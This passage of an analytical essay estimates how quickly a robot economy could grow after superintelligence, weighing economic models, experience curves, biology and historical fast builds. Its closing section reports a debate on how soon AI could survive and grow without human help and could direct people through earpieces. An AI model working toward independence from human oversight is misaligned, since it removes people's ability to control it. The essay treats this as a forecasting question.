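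The method can miss shortages that matter for robots, because a table of industries can't show a shortage of one product within an industry. Precision reducers, for example, are a small part of the much larger gear industry. Binder's readers raised the same point about advanced chips, which one of them expected to be the main obstacle to doubling every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of total capital and that firms could make up for long lead times by expanding the industry further. He also said he hadn't looked closely and might have missed a limit that the tables don't show.

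The readers' concern is reasonable, because once robot makers had taken what chips they could from other buyers, slow growth in ASML's output of chipmaking machines might mean the economy takes more than a year to double.

### Getting up to speed

Binder's one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* estimates how long the United States would take to get there. A simplified version of the model starts with investors putting a share s of the country's output into a fully automated sector each year. That sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g by itself. If c is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, the time until the country's total output has doubled is:

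ln(1 + c × g ÷ s) ÷ g

Because s, the share of output invested, is inside the logarithm, it has little effect on the doubling time. If investors put in 13% of output, about what the United States now spends on new physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve.

Binder's four-year doubling of electricity output, which he treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, comes from his fuller model. In that model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if factories run at emergency hours.

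Converting existing factories barely changes this timetable. When Binder lets the planner dismantle existing buildings and machines and reuse them elsewhere, electricity output doubles a few months sooner at most. Houses and shops make up much of the country's capital and are little use for making machines, and people still need most of the rest. Refitting car plants could produce the first few million robots sooner, but it wouldn't speed up growth in the whole economy much.

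AI 2027's zones can grow faster than this at first because they are small and the rest of the world can supply them. Suppose a zone has $300 billion of capital that would double in 15 months by itself, the rate in Binder's table at present working hours. If outside investors add $300 billion a year, about 1% of American output, the zone's capital doubles in less than seven months. Once the zone has $3 trillion of capital, the same investment shortens the doubling time only from 15 months to 13. Kokotajlo and colleagues are therefore right that trade would speed up the zones, but the effect fades as the zones become large compared with the economies that supply them.

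The scenario is still about two years ahead of Binder's model. If robot production doubled yearly after reaching a million a month, the zones would have made 20 million robots by around the end of 2029, two years after OpenBrain first uses Agent-5. Binder's model takes about four years to reach that number, even though he assumes that robots can do every job from the start.

### Tasks that robots can't do

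Some economists doubt that automation would make the whole economy grow this quickly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend Kremer's weak-link argument from a single product to all the tasks in an economy. They give a formula for how much output rises if machines become infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stays the same:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

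Here s is the share of total spending that goes to the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3.

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1%. Making machines infinitely good at all thinking work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. These estimates depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If σ were 0.75, making machines infinitely good at all thinking work would more than triple output.

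Binder argues that if robots can do all but one task in 20, the people who used to do the other 19 can move to the one that's left, so production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects AI to have learned the remaining task by then. With the same 5% of tasks left to people, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold rise at their preferred σ, because it assumes the freed workers don't move to those tasks. If everyone could move, Binder's 20-fold figure would be reasonable or even low. But a laid-off accountant would need years of training to do an electrician's job. AI instruction might shorten that.

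A 20-fold rise is a little over four doublings. With Binder's slow start, the economy would have perhaps seven or eight years to automate the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti think some tasks might never be automated. Growth would then eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

Their examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring might delay a robot factory. An economy could be short of nurses and teachers while its output of steel and robots doubled every year, and the value of its total output might then grow slowly. Binder counts physical goods without converting them into GDP, so part of the disagreement is about what to measure.

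Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth with a model based on how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. If AI continues the general pattern since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, which would double total output about every 28 years. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth speeds up without limit, but not until around 2060.

These dates are uncertain for several reasons. Jones and Tonetti mark their draft as preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in the past, an approach they call "heroic". Less than three weeks before the date on that draft, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cited the same paper as predicting a growth explosion some time after 2100. The simulation also fixes investment at 20% of output, which is reasonable for an economy with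 human workers but rules out the high reinvestment that produces most of the growth in Binder's model.

Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that the large gains will come late because they require machines to take over nearly all the weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation sooner. It reports that growth in Jones's fastest scenario rises to 13% a year by 2040, while its own forecast is at least 30%. Total output would double in about six years at 13% growth and in under three at 30%.

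Jones and Binder disagree mainly about whether AI will soon be able to do all the tasks in the industrial supply chain. Neither input-output tables nor the history of earlier machines can settle that. If robots can make gears, repair the machines that cut them and wire the building, Binder's result is hard to avoid. If they can't do one of these jobs well, production grows only as fast as people can be trained for that job.

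### Would each doubling come faster than the last?

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become easier to make. If a robot takes half as much work and equipment to build, the same industry can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Products usually become cheaper as firms make more of them, a pattern economists call an experience curve. Its steepness is measured by the number of times production must double before the cost halves.

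| Industry | Doublings of production before the cost halves |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Electrical and other industries | 2 to 5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Todd assumed that the cost of humanoids would fall 20% per doubling, which implies about three doublings. One reader argues that the figure for chips should be nearer two, but Davidson and Hadshar already treat chips as an outlier.

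Even a moderate experience curve makes a large difference. The next table assumes that the first doubling of the robot stock takes a year and that later ones speed up smoothly. Ten doublings would take the world from 20 million robots to 20 billion.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for ten doublings of the stock |
|---|---|
| Growth never speeds up | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
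| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

With a value of three, the tenth doubling would take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar's range therefore allows anything from steady improvement to growth so fast that output soon doubles in less time than it takes to build any factory today.

Past experience curves may not apply to such rapid growth. They usually describe industries that grew over decades, where costs might have fallen partly because of research done in that time. If production doubled every few weeks, engineers would have little time to learn how one model failed before building the next. Most experience curves also track prices, which include wages. Faster doubling in a robot economy depends on using less equipment to build each robot, but firms have often cut costs by using more equipment to save labour.

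A superintelligence might learn more from each robot than human engineers do. If it learned ten times as much, it would reach any given level of efficiency after making a tenth as many robots. That would be a large one-time gain, equal to just over three doublings of experience, but it wouldn't by itself make the learning curve steeper.

### How far biology supports faster doubling

Animals and plants show that complicated things can copy themselves much faster than factories do. In good conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use these doubling times as rough estimates of the fastest growth robots might eventually reach. They prefer animals to bacteria, which can double in hours, because animals have brains and can respond to their surroundings in complicated ways.

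One reader objected that evolution doesn't find the best possible design, so a superintelligence might well design something that multiplies faster than a fruit fly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports this view by noting that a fly can't make a short-term sacrifice to build infrastructure that would help later generations multiply faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues go further and imagine an autonomous robot economy that eventually resembles a new kind of algae, doubling twice a day and covering the oceans in two months.

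These comparisons ignore the supply of energy and materials. A fruit fly hatches on rotting fruit that already contains the energy and nearly all the materials needed to make more flies. A robot factory has to extract iron from ore and purify silicon, which takes far more heat and many more steps. Even flies can't sustain their fastest growth for long. If a pair doubled in number every two days, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in about seven months. Algae in the open ocean usually run short of nutrients such as nitrogen or iron well before they cover the surface.

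Energy also limits how fast output can double with present technology. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post pointed out that a solar panel has to run for some time, its energy payback time, before it has produced as much energy as it took to make. If that takes a year and all the energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels doubles in about eight months. If half the energy goes to factories and robots instead, doubling takes about 17 months. Another reader replied that no law of physics requires a payback time of a year, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a day or two on sunlight.

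Biology is good evidence that the one-year doubling time for today's factories isn't a permanent limit, but poor evidence about the first few years after superintelligence, when the machines available to build anything would still be ordinary ones. Duckweed is mostly water, and nobody knows how to make steel, motors or chips the way a plant makes leaves. Davidson and Hadshar themselves say the Earth might run out of room for robots before the technology was good enough for doublings as fast as those in biology.

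## How much of the delay could superintelligent planning remove?

For the first year or two after superintelligence, people and ordinary machines would still do most of the physical work, so AI would mainly help by planning and organising it better. Faster planning alone would probably speed up a typical factory project by a factor of less than 1.5. Adding round-the-clock work, priority orders and quicker testing might raise that to about three. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume a factor of five, measured from the wartime pace, which was already fast.

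### Where the time goes

| Kind of delay | Example | Usual time | How far better thinking helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding and designing | Designing a robot and the line to build it | Months to years | Removes nearly all of it |
| Coordinating firms | Approving a new supplier of car chips | Several months | Removes most of it, if the other firms answer quickly |
| Waiting in a queue | Large gas turbine | About 5 years | Moves one buyer forward but adds no turbines |
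| Physical processes | Making a wafer of advanced chips | About 3 months | Removes the idle time between steps |
| Learning by trial | Showing that a robot hand survives a year of shifts | Up to a year | Reduces the number of trials, by an unknown amount |

Most of the time spent on coordination goes to waiting for people to reply. A supplier's engineer has to read a drawing, a manager has to approve a price, and lawyers have to agree on a contract. If AI did this work for both the buyer and the supplier, what now takes weeks of letters and meetings could take an afternoon. The supplier's owner could still refuse or hold out for more money.

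Some delays come from queues rather than physical limits. A widely repeated estimate from the 1970s is that a part in a small machine shop spends only about 5% of its time on a machine, and the rest waiting or moving. Chip plants can finish an urgent batch well ahead of the usual schedule by putting it first at every machine. A planner who tracked every part could recover much of this waiting time, but speeding up one batch slows the others unless the machines have spare capacity. Some physical processes can be shortened too. Rapid-setting concrete, for example, can carry traffic within hours, at a higher price.

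Trials are the hardest delay to judge. If failures are random, engineers can run 1,000 robots for a little over a day and, if none fails, be 95% confident that each robot would break down no more than about once a year on average. But this test would miss a gear that wears out in its eleventh month. Engineers could find that kind of wear sooner by overloading the part. For example, the life of a ball bearing falls with the cube of the load, so doubling the load causes a year of wear in about six and a half weeks. Rubber fingers, wiring and grease age in other ways, and engineers often learn how only by watching them fail.

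### A 24-month project

Suppose a factory project takes 24 months, including 8 months of design and coordination, and that the steps follow one another. If superintelligence does the design and coordination ten times faster and changes nothing else, the new length is:

8 ÷ 10 + 16 = 16.8 months

The project is now 1.4 times as fast. Even if design and coordination took no time, it would still need 16 months. A project that starts building before the drawings are finished would gain less, because some of the design time already overlaps with construction.

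Optimists reply that superintelligence would also shorten the other 16 months. The next table breaks down those months using made-up but reasonable numbers. The last column assumes that most of the optimists' methods work.

| Part of the project | Months now | Only design and coordination faster | Other steps shortened too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and coordination | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Waiting in queues | 5 | 5 | 2 |
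| Building, machining and shipping | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Trial runs and fixes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 16.8 | 7.8 |

Going straight to the front of the queue would shorten a buyer's wait in the same proportion as the wait for a gas turbine, which would fall from five years to two. This works for one buyer, or for a government willing to make everyone else wait. It doesn't help with reducers, because robot makers would need many times more of them than are made now.

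Builders can shorten the construction stage by working in three shifts, doing more jobs at the same time and flying in machines that would normally come by sea. If labour sets the pace for half of the seven months, three shifts cut that half to a little over one month. The other half depends on deliveries and on steps such as waiting for concrete to set, and the example assumes that this time halves.

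Errors are harder to correct when crews work at the same time. Vernon (2023), in *How to Build a House in One Day*, points out that builders working in sequence can adjust to earlier errors, for example by cutting a board to fit a warped frame. Crews working at the same time have to trust that every piece will match the plan. Robots that measured constantly might reduce this problem. Vernon expects robot crews to save time mainly by staying on the site day and night and switching trades as needed, so that nobody has to wait for a specialist such as a plumber.

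Vernon estimates that a modern house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of work and that 100 robots could build most houses in a day. At human speed, 100 robots would do 2,400 hours of work in a day, so the largest houses would take about two days. Inspections would then become one of the slowest parts of the job. He suggests assigning an inspector to each crew or letting city officials check the work over video.

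The example's last saving assumes that simulation halves the time spent on trials. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay on the industrial explosion compared this with building rope bridges, which modern engineers can get right on the first attempt because they understand the physics, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Simulators already work well for teaching robots to walk, but less well for soft fingers gripping soft objects, a problem Tesla is stuck on.

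With all of these savings, the project takes 7.8 months and is about three times as fast. A fivefold speed-up requires finishing in 4.8 months. The best way to save the other three months is probably to redesign the robot. If it used no scarce parts and needed few new machines, the queue would disappear and construction might take two months, which would bring the total to 4.8 months. General Motors and Ventec did something similar when they assembled ventilators at benches and delivered the first ones in four weeks.

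### The fastest projects on record

People have sometimes built things very fast without AI. The work not counted in their record times is as useful to know about as the times themselves.

| Project | Time on the clock | What the clock leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| House in a building contest, early 1980s | Under 3 hours | Months of planning by people from every trade |
| Liberty ship *Robert E. Peary*, 1942 | Under 5 days from laying the keel to launch | Building large sections in advance, to a design that shipyards had used hundreds of times |
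| Huoshenshan emergency hospital, Wuhan, 2020 | About 10 days | An existing hospital design and factory-made rooms |
| 57-storey tower in Changsha, China, 2015 | 19 working days | Four and a half months making the modules, and a halt of about a year in a dispute over the height |
| Lockheed XP-80 jet fighter, 1943 | 143 days from start to finished prototype | About 15 more months to the first production aircraft |

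Vernon writes that the builders in the contest used no offsite prefabrication and that the house met the building code. An ordinary house takes 6 to 12 months, so the shortest possible time on site is a tiny fraction of what people accept, mainly because of cost. Most of the workers in the contest waited around to do a few minutes of work, and few builders can hire fifty plumbers at once. A superintelligence might do in minutes the planning that takes a team of professionals months, and with enough robots the idle time would matter less.

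The Changsha tower is probably the best evidence for a fivefold speed-up. Making and stacking the modules took about five months in total, compared with two years or more for an ordinary tower of that height, but the company already had a factory for the modules. The XP-80 supports the sceptics, because Lockheed designed and built the prototype in under five months, then took three times as long to deliver the first production aircraft.

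Average build times improved much less than the records suggest. The first Liberty ships took around 230 days each, and the average eventually fell to about 42, more than a fivefold improvement. Shipyards needed roughly two years and hundreds of ships to get there. If a superintelligence could start near the end of that learning curve, it would save most of those two years. The Liberty ships are the strongest historical evidence that a lack of knowledge, rather than of steel or labour, can limit production.

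### What AI planning has achieved so far

AI systems already do some industrial planning, but with much smaller gains. Amazon, which had just deployed its millionth warehouse robot, said in July 2025 that a new AI model for routing the robots would cut their travel time by 10%. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to assign jobs to Google's data-centre computers, recovering 0.7% of their total capacity. ALICE Technologies, which sells software for simulating construction schedules, advertises average savings of 17% of a project's duration. All these figures come from the companies themselves, which have good reason to advertise their best results.

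The gains were small partly because the companies were already well organised. Google had spent years improving its scheduling, so it had little slack left. Industries that change slowly and have many separate contractors, such as construction, probably have more slack.

Gains have been larger in laboratories, where the methods are closer to those of AI 2027's zones. In December 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment with the start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method of copying DNA. A human scientist tried them and sent back the results, which GPT-5 used to choose the next changes. The final method was 79 times as efficient as the original. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a similar experiment in which GPT-5 used an automated laboratory to test more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells. The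 experiment cut the production cost by 40% compared with the best earlier result.

These experiments support the claim that AI can learn quickly from physical trials. But the AI in the second experiment still needed to test a very large number of mixtures, which was possible because each was a tiny drop that a machine could prepare cheaply. A trial of a factory line or a robot hand costs far more and takes longer. Both experiments measured the quality of the final method, not how much sooner a project finished.

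### Can AI direction raise physical output tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold before robots do much of the work. They multiply gains of 2, 3 and 2 to get 12, then round down. Gains of that size could plausibly come from more workers, more output per hour worked, and longer running hours for the same machines.

Doubling the number of workers looks possible. About three in five American workers have office, professional or sales jobs, and about one in five works in factories, construction, transport or mining. If a third of the first group moved into the second, the second would double. American manufacturing employment grew by roughly 60% during the Second World War, so a doubling isn't far beyond what has happened before. But AI would have to displace office workers, or the zones would have to pay them to leave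 their jobs.

Tripling output per hour is harder. The aircraft plants Ilzetzki studied raised theirs by about 40% in a little over two years. Shipyards roughly halved the hours of work needed to build a Liberty ship between 1941 and 1944, doubling output per hour. Economists find that, within a narrow American industry, a factory near the most productive end makes about twice as much from the same inputs as one near the least productive end. Bringing every plant up to the best current standard would therefore less than double average productivity. A threefold gain would need methods that no factory uses today, though a superintelligence might find them.

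Longer hours would probably speed up growth by less than a factor of two. In Binder's model, running plants at emergency hours makes the economy grow about 1.4 times as fast.

These gains also overlap. A factory with one set of machines can double its workers only by adding shifts, so counting both the extra workers and the extra hours counts the same gain twice. With 1.4 times the hours and twice the output per hour, existing plants would make about three times as much. If the gains were fully separate, doubling the workers as well would raise that to almost six times. A tenfold rise would therefore need new machines, which take time to make. Even the war effort only doubled total American industrial production.

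A planner could meet AI 2027's early target of 12 million robots without a tenfold rise, by redirecting a small part of present output, as long as that part included enough gears. At 80 kilograms each, the robots would weigh about a million tons, less than 1% of the weight of the cars the world makes each year. The tenfold estimate matters more later, when the zones need steel, power and machinery on a much larger scale.

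### Kokotajlo's case for a lower bound

Kokotajlo thinks that if superintelligence is involved at every level, forecasts that speed up human industry by something like a factor of five should be treated as the slowest plausible outcome. One of his reasons is that superintelligence would need less experience. It could study two decades of records from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics. He guesses that within a week it could plan how to refit existing factories to make about a million slightly improved humanoids a year, and that carrying out the plan would take six months.

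Tesla's refit of its Fremont line suggests that six months is a reasonable time for installing the equipment, but Musk expects production to take at least another year to reach full speed. A better design would shorten that ramp-up, but nobody knows whether it would eliminate it.

Kokotajlo's other main argument is that some companies already move much faster than others. He suggests that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, works about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and that physical bottlenecks therefore can't be that strict. He expects superintelligence to be at least as far ahead of Musk as Musk is ahead of typical competitors, and points out that, unlike Musk, an AI can run many copies of itself.

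SpaceX first reached orbit about six and a half years after its founding, while Blue Origin took more than 24 years. Some of that gap was by choice, because Blue Origin stayed small for a long time and concentrated on short flights that don't reach orbit. SpaceX also lost its first three rockets before one worked, and it learned from the crashes. Musk missed his targets for Optimus despite having plenty of money and his own factories, which suggests that those advantages aren't enough to prevent delays.

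A superintelligence could do anything human planners have done, so the wartime pace is a lower bound on its speed if it starts from equally good conditions. American factories in 1942 had finished designs, new plants built over the previous two years and a government that banned civilian car production. If the zones lacked any of those, even a superintelligence might not match that pace.

The speedup is also smaller when measured against wartime projects, because wartime managers already ran extra shifts, built in parallel and gave urgent orders priority. In the 24-month example, suppose they had achieved the full savings on queues and construction but none on design or trials. Their project would have taken 17 months, so the superintelligent version, at 7.8 months, would be only about 2.2 times as fast. The redesign that cuts the total to 4.8 months would make it 3.5 times as fast, still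 less than five.

Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence might find new technology, such as tiny machines that assemble things molecule by molecule, and says he can't set an upper limit on the speed. That may be true, but it isn't evidence for any particular date. In AI 2027, the first million robots a month come from ordinary factories.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the limits are mostly outside the AI. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI affects the world through a long series of steps, each with its own speed limit. Developers must create a capability and build it into products, people must learn to use the products, and organisations and laws must adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, because AI systems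 face external bottlenecks that "cannot be overcome by improving their technical design".

One of their examples is American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the problems this causes are obvious. Better software has been available for decades, but no institution has been able to agree on the change, pay for it and carry it out.

Narayanan also thinks that AI has to learn by doing. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra splits Narayanan's argument into two parts: developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while the system makes mistakes. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the examples of self-driving cars, which took decades, and the electrification of factories. For years, factory owners mostly replaced one large steam engine with one large electric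 motor. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

This argument is strongest for AI that has to spread through existing firms, hospitals and governments. It is weaker for the zones in AI 2027, which are new organisations with a single planner, so nobody has to persuade foremen to change old layouts. Factory owners took decades to learn how best to use electric motors, but a superintelligence might work out how best to use robots before the first plant opened.

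Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar exception in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they write that an attacker using AI can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A zone could also skip much of that process, although it would still have to deal with suppliers, officials and workers outside it.

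Self-driving cars may also be a poor comparison for factory robots. Vernon points out that cutting a board in the wrong place matters much less than running over a pedestrian. Robots can work beside people who catch their mistakes, and a company can fence off a factory floor. But robots still need data from real use, since a robot has to handle thousands of different parts before anyone knows which ones it drops.

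Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so their predictions have little bearing on a world that contains it. They admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

### Lee and Cotra on 100 million robots

In a debate with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee took the sceptical view. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots. They were discussing how soon AI could survive and grow without human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

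Lee's range of ten to twenty years to reach 100 million robots looks like good ordinary industrial growth. If makers produced 10,000 robots in the first year, production would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year to reach that total in ten years, or about 1.5-fold a year to reach it in twenty. BYD grew about 1.9-fold a year in its best three years. In AI 2027, the zones would pass 100 million robots roughly four years after Agent-5 is first used if production doubled every year after reaching a million a month. Lee's estimate is two and a half to five times as long, so most of the disagreement is about how much superintelligence would speed up production.

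Part of Lee's case comes from Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on pavements and university campuses. When he visited six years before the debate, the robots seemed to work well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects the reasons were reliability, repairs and thin profit margins. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects the company to need years more to build vehicles and get approvals.

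Neither company had superintelligent managers or a government in a hurry, and low profits would matter much less for a robot that could do most manual work. Lee raises a better objection, that a robot will never pay for itself if a motor in its elbow fails after a week and it has to go back to the factory. A large fleet of robots could repair each other, and if each robot broke down once a week and took another robot half a day to repair, the fleet would spend about 7% of its time on repairs. Getting the parts would be a bigger problem. Replacing one reducer a week in each robot would use 52 a year, on top of the 22 in the original robot, and would more than triple demand for a part that is already likely to run short.

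Cotra replies that the robots on sale today are limited mainly by their software. She asked Lee whether they should simply extrapolate if everyone agreed the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. He accepted that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it starts, but said reliability doesn't, since Waymo handled 99% of cases a decade ago and nobody could forecast when it would reach 99.99%. Lee also thinks specialised machines, with a person carrying parts to them, will often be cheaper than humanoids. That would slow the spread of humanoids, but a zone could use the same arrangement to raise output.

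Lee agrees with AI 2027 that AI could run a society by telling people with cameras and earpieces exactly what to do. He thinks this could happen a decade or more before robots could replace those people, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra suggested that a thousand such people might eventually be enough to support an AI population, with robots doing the rest. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because someone has to be at each mine, telephone pole and crawl space. AI 2027's zones could buy from the rest of the world at first, so they wouldn't need to cover every job themselves.

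Their last major disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know which settings each machine needs. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on those jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Trial and error would still take time, since each trial in a chip plant can last months. But in AI 2027 the workers haven't disappeared, and the zones can pay them to explain what they know. Lee's example is therefore a better argument against AI surviving alone than against a fast start with human help.
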